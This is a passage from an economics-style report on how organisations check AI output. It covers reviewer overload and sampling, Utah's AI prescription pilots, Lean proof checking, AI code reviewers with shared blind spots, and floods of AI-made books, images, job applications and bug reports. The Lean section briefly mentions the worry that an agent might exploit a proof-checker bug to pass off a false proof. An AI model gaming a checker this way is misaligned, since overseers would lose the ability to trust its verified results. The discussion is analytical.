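The share of outputs containing a missed error has fallen from 0.5% to 0.3%, but there are so many more outputs that the total harm could still be greater. Managers who see only the caught errors would conclude that everything was improving.

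### Hiring reviewers and limiting what reaches them

Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if the checking workload keeps growing faster than their productivity. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15% would almost double the time left before the overload. If the workload and reviewers' productivity both grew by 30% a year, perhaps because of better tools for reviewers, the overload would never happen.

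Managers can also reduce waiting without hiring anyone, by having reviewers share a queue. If two reviewers can each clear 10 items a day and each receive 9.5, an item takes two days on average with separate queues but about one day with a shared queue, because neither reviewer is idle while the other has a backlog. This works only if both reviewers understand all the work. In software, people who already know the code do most of the reviews, as the section on review delays described.

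Naito proposes that institutions open to submissions from anyone limit how much work enters review. The institution would estimate each submission's reviewing time from things it can count, such as pages, claims and references, and admit only as much as its reviewers can handle. The rest would have to wait or meet some other condition. In Naito's simulations, this delays overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. However, the simulations use assumed numbers, and submitters might learn to write short applications that are just as hard to check.

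### Smaller batches and better samples

Reviewers often save effort by checking several pieces of work in one sitting, but large batches let an agent repeat a mistake. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to get familiar with a subject and 20 minutes to check each plan. Twelve plans take 250 minutes in one batch and 280 minutes in four batches of three. With the smaller batches, the reviewer can return the first three plans after 70 minutes. If the agent has misread a map, it can correct the mistake before drafting the other nine.

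When there is too much to check, reviewers should start where an hour of checking prevents the most harm. Suppose they have time to check 100 of 1,000 outputs. Of the 1,000, 100 are risky, each with a 10% chance of a $10,000 error, and the other 900 each have a 1% chance of a $1,000 error. Checking a random sample would cover about 10 risky outputs and prevent about $10,900 of damage. Checking all the risky ones would prevent about $100,000.

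But an organisation that never checks the outputs it considers safe will not notice if they become dangerous. If it moves 10 of the 100 checks to randomly chosen safe outputs, it prevents about $10,000 less damage. That may be a reasonable price for learning whether its judgement of which outputs are risky is still right.

### Checking only the end of a chain

Organisations can also save checking time by having AI do several steps in a row and having a person check only the final result, as Demirer and colleagues describe. Adding a step to the chain doesn't add checking time per attempt, but it makes the attempt more likely to fail.

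If the final check takes 10 minutes and the chain succeeds 80% of the time, the firm needs 12.5 minutes of checking per success. If it adds a step that AI gets right 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 72% of the time and checking rises to 13.9 minutes per success. Even if a person could do the added step perfectly in five minutes, the firm should leave it to the AI, because the AI's mistakes add only 1.4 minutes of checking. In the data that Demirer and colleagues collected, AI was indeed more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring steps.

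This calculation assumes that the final check catches every mistake. If it misses one failed result in ten, adding the step raises the share of accepted results that are wrong from 2.4% to 3.7%. Early mistakes can also be hard to see at the end; a report based on last year's data may look perfect. For steps like fetching data, a short check in the middle is probably worth the time, even if the AI rarely fails there.

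### Utah's acne prescriptions as a checking schedule

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Some doubt would remain even if a physician found no errors in the AI's first 500 cases. If a physician finds no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, because a rate that high would produce no errors only about 5% of the time. That limit is 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. Later patients may also differ from the first 500, and a new version of the AI would make the old record less relevant.

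The more prescriptions a physician samples each week, the sooner they would notice a problem. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week and four are wrong.

| Prescriptions checked per week | Chance of finding an error in a given week | Average time until the first is found | Wrong prescriptions issued by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19% | 5.4 weeks | about 21 |
| 100 | 69% | 1.5 weeks | about 6 |

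These numbers assume that the physician recognises every error. Twenty checks a week may be enough for acne, since the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but would be too few for drugs that can kill.

An earlier Utah pilot, which uses AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, has a longer schedule of checks. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the rule as 250 checks for each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with blood-pressure drugs is weak evidence about antidepressants. A 10% sample grows with the number of patients,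 so physicians find problems sooner but spend more and more time checking.

The advocacy group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warns that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. One way to reduce this risk is to adjust the review schedule based on results, for example by returning to full review after a serious error or a new version of the AI.

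The state also relies on liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's twelve-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. In Catalini's model, this should raise the verification budget, because the company saves money by catching errors before they hurt patients.

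### Signs that review has become nominal

Review is nominal when people still approve outputs but no longer really check them. Naito expects this to happen when an organisation fails the capacity test for a long time while its reviewers remain responsible for the results. The simplest sign is how long reviews take. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word plan takes 12 minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in two minutes has not read all of it.

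Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of the agent's requests for permission, which could mean that the requests are almost always harmless or that people click without looking. Errors that surface later are better evidence of how carefully people check. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The reviewers of those papers evidently hadn't looked up every reference.

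Reviewers may also check carefully but have no power to block what they reject. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review that records a rejection from a gate that prevents the rejected action. A team can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless test change and seeing whether the change is released anyway.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers check by planting errors in the work. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. If they also caught 30 real errors in the same period, the work probably contained about 50 real errors, so about 20 got through. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and somebody has to remove any that reviewers miss before the work is used. An organisation could repeat the test whenever the volume of output grows or a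 new model arrives, because reviewers are most likely to start checking less at those times.

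## Machine checking: tests, formal proofs and AI reviewers

When agents produce more than people can check, an organisation can have computers do some of the checking. The three main methods each guarantee something different.

| Method | What a pass establishes | What people have to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic tests | The program gave the right result on the inputs tried | Inputs, and a way to recognise a wrong result |
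| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the statement covers | An exact statement, and often a model of the computer the program runs on |
| Review by another AI model | The model found nothing wrong | A description of the goal in ordinary language |

### Automatic tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the city with the lead pipes has a program that schedules water shut-offs. An engineer writes a test that enters a street of twelve houses and checks that each house appears in the schedule exactly once. The computer can repeat the test after every change to the program with almost no extra work, even if agents make a thousand changes a week.

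But the test covers only the streets that somebody entered, and nobody can enter them all. Even a ten-byte file has 2⁸⁰ possible contents, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 38 million years. Programmers therefore use *fuzzing*, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but an attacker can succeed with a single input that the fuzzer never tried.

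A crash is also easy to recognise, unlike a schedule that runs smoothly but leaves out one house. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs like this, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. A model can suggest unwritten rules, but they may be wrong, so a search that finds no logic bugs doesn't show that there are none.

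Agents often write the tests as well as the program, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both. If an agent assumes that a block of flats counts as one house, its program will schedule one visit and its test will expect one. Tests are better evidence when they come from someone who hasn't seen the code or from an older program that people already trust.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

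A formal proof can cover every case at once. For example, testing could check only some pairs of even numbers, but a proof can show that the sum of any two is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum, 2m + 2n, equals 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even.

A proof assistant is a program that checks such arguments step by step. Most of this section concerns Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand. Each step of a Lean proof has to follow from a definition, a logical rule or a theorem that Lean has already checked. Lean would reject a proof that included the step 2m + 2n = 2mn, because no rule justifies it.

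Lean accepts a proof only if a small part of its code, called the *kernel*, has checked it. An unreliable AI model can therefore write the proof without making the result unreliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner, a programmer who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few serious ones for years. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and several turned up in the kernel and other proof checkers within a short time. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

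Lean's developers recommend running several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A public comparison now includes 36 checkers. Breitner wrote one, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof. That formal proof relies on set theory, which most mathematicians take for granted.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

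On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, describes where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it, and would understand very little at that speed.

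The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it.
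2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) logged much of this in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of release. All 175,187 files compiled. The independent checker nanoda then verified the complete proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

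The checking went so fast partly because people had already done the slow work of defining the zeta function in Mathlib and stating the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that project. The statement, which takes up a single line of Sutherland's log, is that every zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the already known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes, Alpöge could not have adjusted this wording to suit his proof.

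Large proofs still take a lot of compute to check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores. A 240-million-line Lean library took over 240,000 processor hours to build, according to its builders, quoted in a post by theHigherGeometer (2026). A thousand processors could do that in about ten days, and renting processors is much easier than finding another number theorist.

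### Proofs about ordinary software

Many software companies would like proof that their programs can't crash. Until recently, producing one took years of expert work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's argument, gives the standard example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

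Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzzing tests into formal statements. A test that had tried many inputs without a crash became the claim that no input could cause one. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the Rocq proof assistant, and along the way it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

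EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries' code, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. A program that uses a library in some other way may still crash.

The comparison with seL4 therefore overstates the progress somewhat. The seL4 proof established that the code does what its specification describes, a much stronger property than not crashing. Anthropic's write-up also has fifteen authors, so the project needed a fair amount of human work. Still, nobody could have afforded to give 123 libraries even this weaker guarantee at anything near what seL4 cost. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. That result is closer to seL4's, and its specification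 came from a standard that people had already written.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last either. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip's security firm believes is the first published proof to cover an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to finish.

### Whether the statement is the right one

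A proof assistant can't check whether the property being proved is the right one. Suppose the city wants proof that its scheduling program never leaves a house without water for more than eight hours at a time. A schedule that turns the water off for almost eight hours, on for one minute and off for another eight satisfies this rule, so the proof would be valid even though residents would be furious.

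Mathematicians make the same kind of mistake. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can quickly spot this error in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines.

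One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which human mathematicians proved across many journal articles. An AI system from the company Axiom recently proved it in Lean. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is reasonable, although a wrong definition can also make a theorem too easy to prove.

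Readers can also misjudge what a proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard writes on Xena that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, claims to settle a question from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would have trusted a theorem that the code did not prove.

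*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) draws the same conclusion about software. The head of Claude Code had asked Claude to translate some of Anthropic's code into Lean, and a few short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that a run like this doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model of the program and the properties somebody chose to state. As proofs get easier to produce, they expect choosing the model and the properties to become the bottleneck. They work for a firm that sells this kind of expertise, but Buzzard's examples support their argument.

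An organisation can test a statement before relying on it. Engineers can list a few results they would obviously reject, such as the one-minute water supply, and ask an agent to prove that the statement rules them out. Two people can also write the statement separately, and an agent can try to prove that the versions are equivalent. If it finds a case where they differ, the two people can discuss it. Both methods take some human time, but far less than checking the program itself.

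### Understanding a result that is certainly correct

A certified result may still be hard to use if nobody understands it. The day after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified, KIberblick pointed out that nobody had yet understood the proof.

A shorter example shows how far apart checking and understanding can be. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a set of numbers into another set using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If such a rule can be undone near every point, the conjecture predicts that it can be undone everywhere. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample with three numbers, which Tao (2026) prints in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. With x, y and z as the inputs, the three outputs are

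(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The inputs (0, 0, −¼) and (1, −³⁄₂, ¹³⁄₂) both give (−¼, 0, 0), as anyone can confirm by hand. Nobody can undo the rule everywhere, because that output could have come from either input. Another short calculation shows that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the rule can be undone near every point. Any other nonzero constant would also show this.

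The mathematician Terence Tao calls this verification extremely quick but writes that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". For a formula this complicated, the determinant could have had 1,329 other terms, but they all cancel. Other mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to rely on as few coincidences as he could. The conjecture was still open for two numbers when he wrote. The formula alone offers few clues about whether a similar example exists there, but an explanation of why it works might help people judge.

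OpenAI has started to treat understanding as a separate job. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which it published in October 2026 with three new discoveries, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand the results. Hundreds of AI-written papers still need readers, so another month of such a group's time could well add more to mathematics than another hundred proofs.

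People can get some of the benefit of a machine-checked proof without understanding it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true, and all of them hold unconditionally once a proof of the hypothesis is certified. Similarly, a company that wants a software library not to crash doesn't need to read 600,000 lines of proof. Understanding matters more when people want to reuse the method on another problem or have to explain a decision to someone it affects.

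Piling up certified results that nobody has read also carries risks. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports putting mathematics into proof assistants on a large scale, but warns that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. A badly chosen definition, for instance, becomes harder to replace as more theorems depend on it.

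### Review by another AI model

Many goals can't be stated formally. No test can settle whether a letter to homeowners is tactful, or whether a code change solves the customer's actual problem. An AI reviewer can at least give an opinion on such questions, and it can read far more than a person can.

AI review has not yet removed the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and 2,590 survey responses collected there in July and August 2026. Developers reported that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes.

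AI review may still save time. The developers with the most changes to review have the strongest reason to try it, which could hide a benefit. A company could test this by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams. In the survey, 71% of developers agreed and 14% disagreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 56% agreed and 15% disagreed that they spent more effort checking whether a change addressed the right problem. An AI reviewer that finds small mistakes leaves most of this work to people, so its benefit might be limited.

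Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their changes through AI review before submitting them. At the 30% rejection rate from the earlier example, each change needs 1.43 human checks on average. If authors fixed enough problems beforehand to lower the rate to 10%, each change would need 1.11 checks, saving reviewers 22% of their time. Developers also found it helpful when their organisation wrote down unstated knowledge about the code for AI tools to use.

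An AI reviewer can also create work. LeadDev, a publisher for software teams, surveyed 377 engineers and managers, and 74% said they always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). If a tool makes five comments on each change and each comment takes two minutes to verify, the tool has to save more than ten minutes per change to be worth using.

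CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about their review capacity. This is a reason for caution about the 45% of respondents who called that capacity their biggest bottleneck. The survey also found, less conveniently for the sponsor's industry, that in 47% of cases respondents' organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written.

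### When reviewers miss the same mistakes

An agent that misreads a request may well misread it again when it reviews the result. Different models may also share some mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models in 2025 and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure could be higher or lower for code review, which is a different task.

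Even a moderate overlap in the bugs that AI reviewers miss greatly reduces the value of extra reviewers. Suppose a batch of code contains 100 bugs and each reviewer misses 20 of them. If their mistakes are independent, a second reviewer misses a fifth of what the first missed, which leaves 4 bugs. If instead every reviewer misses the same 10 bugs, plus a random 10 of the other 90, two reviewers together leave about 11.

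| AI reviewers | Bugs missed by all, independent mistakes | Bugs missed by all, 10 bugs invisible to every model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 10.0 |

Because the AI reviewers share a blind spot, a third one finds only one more bug. A person who finds half of the bugs the first two miss would find five or six, even though that person is a worse reviewer than either model.

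A team can't discover such a blind spot by comparing its AI reviewers with each other. The usual way to estimate a total from two incomplete searches is to multiply the numbers that each search found and divide by the number that both found. In the example, each reviewer finds 80 bugs, and about 71 of those are found by both. The estimate is 80 × 80 / 71.1 = 90 bugs, which is 10 too few because it leaves out the bugs that neither reviewer can see. Planted bugs can reveal the problem if people choose them from failures that actually happened. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted bugs and 11 are missed by both, that is far more than the 4 expected by chance.

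The reviewers should therefore differ in more than the company that made them. One could receive the customer's original request without the author's explanation, while another tries to write a test that makes the program fail. If the program fails that test, nobody has to trust the reviewer's opinion. Methods for monitoring advanced AI models are still imperfect, so an AI reviewer's approval is weaker evidence than a passed test or a proof.

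### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how exactly people can state the goal and how much harm a mistake would do.

| | A mistake is cheap to undo | A mistake is costly or permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can state the goal exactly | Automatic tests | Formal proof, with a person checking the statement |
| People can state part of it | Tests for that part, AI review for the rest | Proof or tests for that part, a person for the rest |
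| People can only judge the result by reading it | AI review, with a person checking a random sample | A person checks every item, with AI review as an extra |

In the city, a test is enough to confirm that the costs in a plan add up to the total. Software that opens and closes water valves needs a formal proof that it never opens two particular valves at once. An AI model can review routine letters to homeowners if an official reads some of them each week. But an official should personally review which neighbourhoods have to wait longest, because people disagree about what would be fair, and a child who drinks lead while waiting can suffer permanent harm.

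A rough calculation can settle doubtful cases. Suppose that, even with good tests, the valve software has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. If a proof would rule out three-quarters of these failures, it is worth up to $15,000 a year. An engineer who spends 100 hours at $60 an hour writing and checking the statement costs $6,000, which leaves up to $9,000 in the first year for agents and compute.

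The proof should take less human work in later years. Whenever somebody changes the software, an agent has to prove the property again, but the engineer's statement stays the same. Formal proof is therefore most attractive for software that changes often but must always obey the same rule. If the rule itself changes every month, people have to keep rewriting and rechecking the statement, and tests with AI review are probably a better use of their time.

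## Getting noticed: the limited attention of audiences and gatekeepers

A plan can pass every check and still change nothing because nobody reads it. In the city with the lead pipes, agents can write an accurate and tactful letter to every homeowner, but the crews can't start on a batch until the owners have opened the letter, thought about it and agreed.

Too much output affects audiences and gatekeepers differently. An audience can ignore most of what it receives. Someone looking for a novel doesn't read the other 300,000 books that came out that month, so the overlooked authors bear most of the loss. A gatekeeper, such as a recruiter or the maintainer of a software project, is supposed to look at everything, so the gatekeeper loses hours first. Good applicants lose out later, when the gatekeeper starts to skim.

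### How an audience divides its attention

If readers spend A hours a month on new books and N books come out, the average book gets A/N hours. When N triples and A stays the same, the average falls by two-thirds.

Readers don't divide their time evenly. Suppose 1,000 new books share 100,000 hours of reading, and the top ten in the store's ranking get half of it, or 5,000 hours each. The other 990 get about 51 hours each. If 3,000 books come out and the top ten still get half, each still gets 5,000 hours, while the rest get about 17. If the new books are as good as the old ones, a book that would have ranked tenth will rank about thirtieth, and its author loses nearly all their readers. Readers gain, because their top ten now come from three times as many books.

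But somebody has to find the best ten books. If each book needs ten hours of trial reading before the store can rank it properly, 1,000 books take up 10% of all reading time and 3,000 take up 30%. University of Florida (2026) describes a study of this problem, in which too much barely acceptable work congests recommendation systems and hides the best work. The study also suggests that consumers will get better content as the tools improve.

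### Books: three times as many, slightly more value

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, drew a random sample of over 330,000 from the ten million e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025, and ran an AI detector on the opening pages of about 48,000. Monthly releases rose from roughly 100,000 to over 300,000. Amazon told reporters that its own figures showed less growth but would not share them, according to FlowingData (2026). The share of books with detected AI text was close to zero until 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. The near-zero share before ChatGPT suggests that the detector is reliable, since a faulty one would have flagged older books too.

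Books with AI text averaged 5.9 reader ratings and other books averaged 81.9, but many of the human-written books had been on sale for years longer. After adjusting for age, category and month of release, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books attract about 61% fewer ratings. Much of this gap comes from which authors use AI. When they compared books by the same author, a little over a third of the gap remained, and that remainder shrank from 2023 to 2025.

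The influx of new books improved those ranked below the 200 most-read new books in each category and month, but not the top 200. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond the price they pay, by about 7% in 2025, with a range of 3% to 10% depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. The latest version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of about 5% for 2023 to 2025, calculated by a different method.

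Three times as many books gave readers a few percent more value, which resembles the flat use of new phone apps. Even this estimate may be too high, because the model leaves out the time readers spend sifting through books. However, writers who were already publishing before 2023 have released more books since then, so the increase does not seem to have driven them away.

### Images: more sales, but fewer for human artists

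Buyers of stock images reacted more strongly. In December 2022 a large marketplace began to accept AI-made images, but required labels on them and kept them out of certain markets. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam used the difference between the open and closed markets to estimate the effects, which Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, summarises:

| Effect of allowing AI images | Change |
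| --- | --- |
| Images produced | +136% |
| Total sales | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −28% |
| Active artists who don't use AI | −29% |

For every 100 images the marketplace sold before, it now sells 182, of which 72 are made without AI and 110 with it. Demand was clearly not fixed, possibly because a company can always add another picture to its website, while a reader has limited time. But sales grew more slowly than production, so sales per image produced fell by about 23% (1.82/2.36). In an earlier version, Lam and Goldberg (2025) explain how this kind of congestion depends on AI's cost and quality advantages.

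Pixiv, a website for anime and manga art, records when users bookmark each work, which is a better measure of attention than sales. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied the launch of an AI image generator in October 2022. The generator was good at single illustrations but bad at comics, where a character has to look the same in every panel. A month later, AI had made 22% of new illustrations and 4% of new comics. Bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics.

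That is more than dilution alone would cause. If viewers had spread the same attention evenly over all new illustrations, each human-made one would have lost at most about 22%. The AI images may have put some viewers off browsing illustrations. Or some viewers may have switched to comics, which the comparison would count twice, as a loss for illustrations and a gain for comics. Either way, the drop was largest for works based on the games and series that AI users copied most, such as Genshin Impact.

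Illustrators uploaded about 10% fewer works than they otherwise would have, and the most productive 1% uploaded about 15% fewer, probably because they had lost attention. The data cover only the first six months after the launch, so they can't show whether these artists came back.

### Why cheap production floods gatekeepers

A sender has a reason to submit something whenever

chance of success × value of success > cost of submitting.

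For a $1,000 prize, an entry that costs $20 to prepare is worth sending if its chance of winning is above 2%. If AI cuts the cost to $0.02, the chance only needs to be above 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

Suppose a contest has one winner and every entry is equally likely to win. People keep entering until an entry's expected winnings are no more than its cost. The judge needs six minutes to read each entry.

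| Cost of entering | Break-even chance | Number of entries | Judge's reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 2% | 50 | 5 hours |
| $0.02 | 0.002% | 50,000 | 5,000 hours |
| $0.02 plus a $5 fee | 0.5% | 199 | 20 hours |

The entrants together spend $1,000 in each of the first two rows, but the judge's work grows a thousandfold. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $250,000 to award a $1,000 prize. The $5 fee in the last row equals the cost of reading one entry, so each entrant pays for the judge's time spent on their entry.

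Real floods are smaller, because few contests have 50,000 people who know about them. But they are large enough to matter. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, write that many firms now receive several times more job applications than in earlier years. On the freelance website Freelancer.com, employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, the economist Anaïs Galdin says in Dartmouth's Tuck School's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

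### When a good letter stops meaning anything

Gatekeepers used to save time by looking for signs of effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why this can work. Suppose a tailored application takes a strong candidate one hour and a weak one three hours, and a chance at the job is worth two hours' work to either. Only the strong candidate will write one, so the employer can identify strong candidates without testing anyone. If AI writes the application in two minutes, both candidates send one and the employer can't tell them apart. The economist Judd Kessler calls the result "cheap talk" in Fortune (2026).

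In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after language models became common. They used a language model to score how well each application fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models were common, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

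To find out how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers, who tend to charge more, could no longer use applications to show they were worth it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com after it launched its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them from letters written with it. However, they found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the following months.

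These results are partly compatible. The simulation predicts only a 1.5% fall in total hiring, which would be easy to miss, and most of the damage it predicts comes from changes in who gets hired. It also removes the signal completely, whereas in 2023 the tool wrote only about 17% of the letters. The 19% is therefore better read as an estimate of what employers lose if written applications become worthless and nothing replaces them.

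After AI spoiled the earlier signal, employers seem to have relied more on workers' reputation scores. The link between a worker's score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger. But reputation seems to have always been a weak signal, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and the other things employers can see about a worker explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Newcomers also have no reputation to show.

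Human effort may still help applicants get noticed. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, reports two experiments on cover letters, some of which applicants had written with ChatGPT. Recruiters from large Dutch companies such as Philips and Rabobank judged the letters, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026). The AI letters were better but did not win more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in the standard passages that recruiters care less about. *Labor market signals* also reports that recruiters valued good human-written letters more when they learned that applicants were using AI. On Freelancer.com, workers got more offers when they spent longer editing the AI's draft, though this may be because they put more effort into applying for jobs that suited them.

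### Security reports that maintainers have to read

Maintainers of free software face a harder version of this problem, because ignoring a report of a security flaw can be dangerous. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spend at least half an hour on every report. If 5% of reports are real, the team spends at least 30 person-hours for each real vulnerability it learns about.

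Until the end of January 2026, curl paid rewards for reports of flaws, averaging a little over $1,000, close to the prize in the example above. Ending the rewards reduces what people gain from a successful report instead of making reports harder to submit. It doesn't directly shut anyone out, but people who look for flaws for a living have less reason to look at curl.

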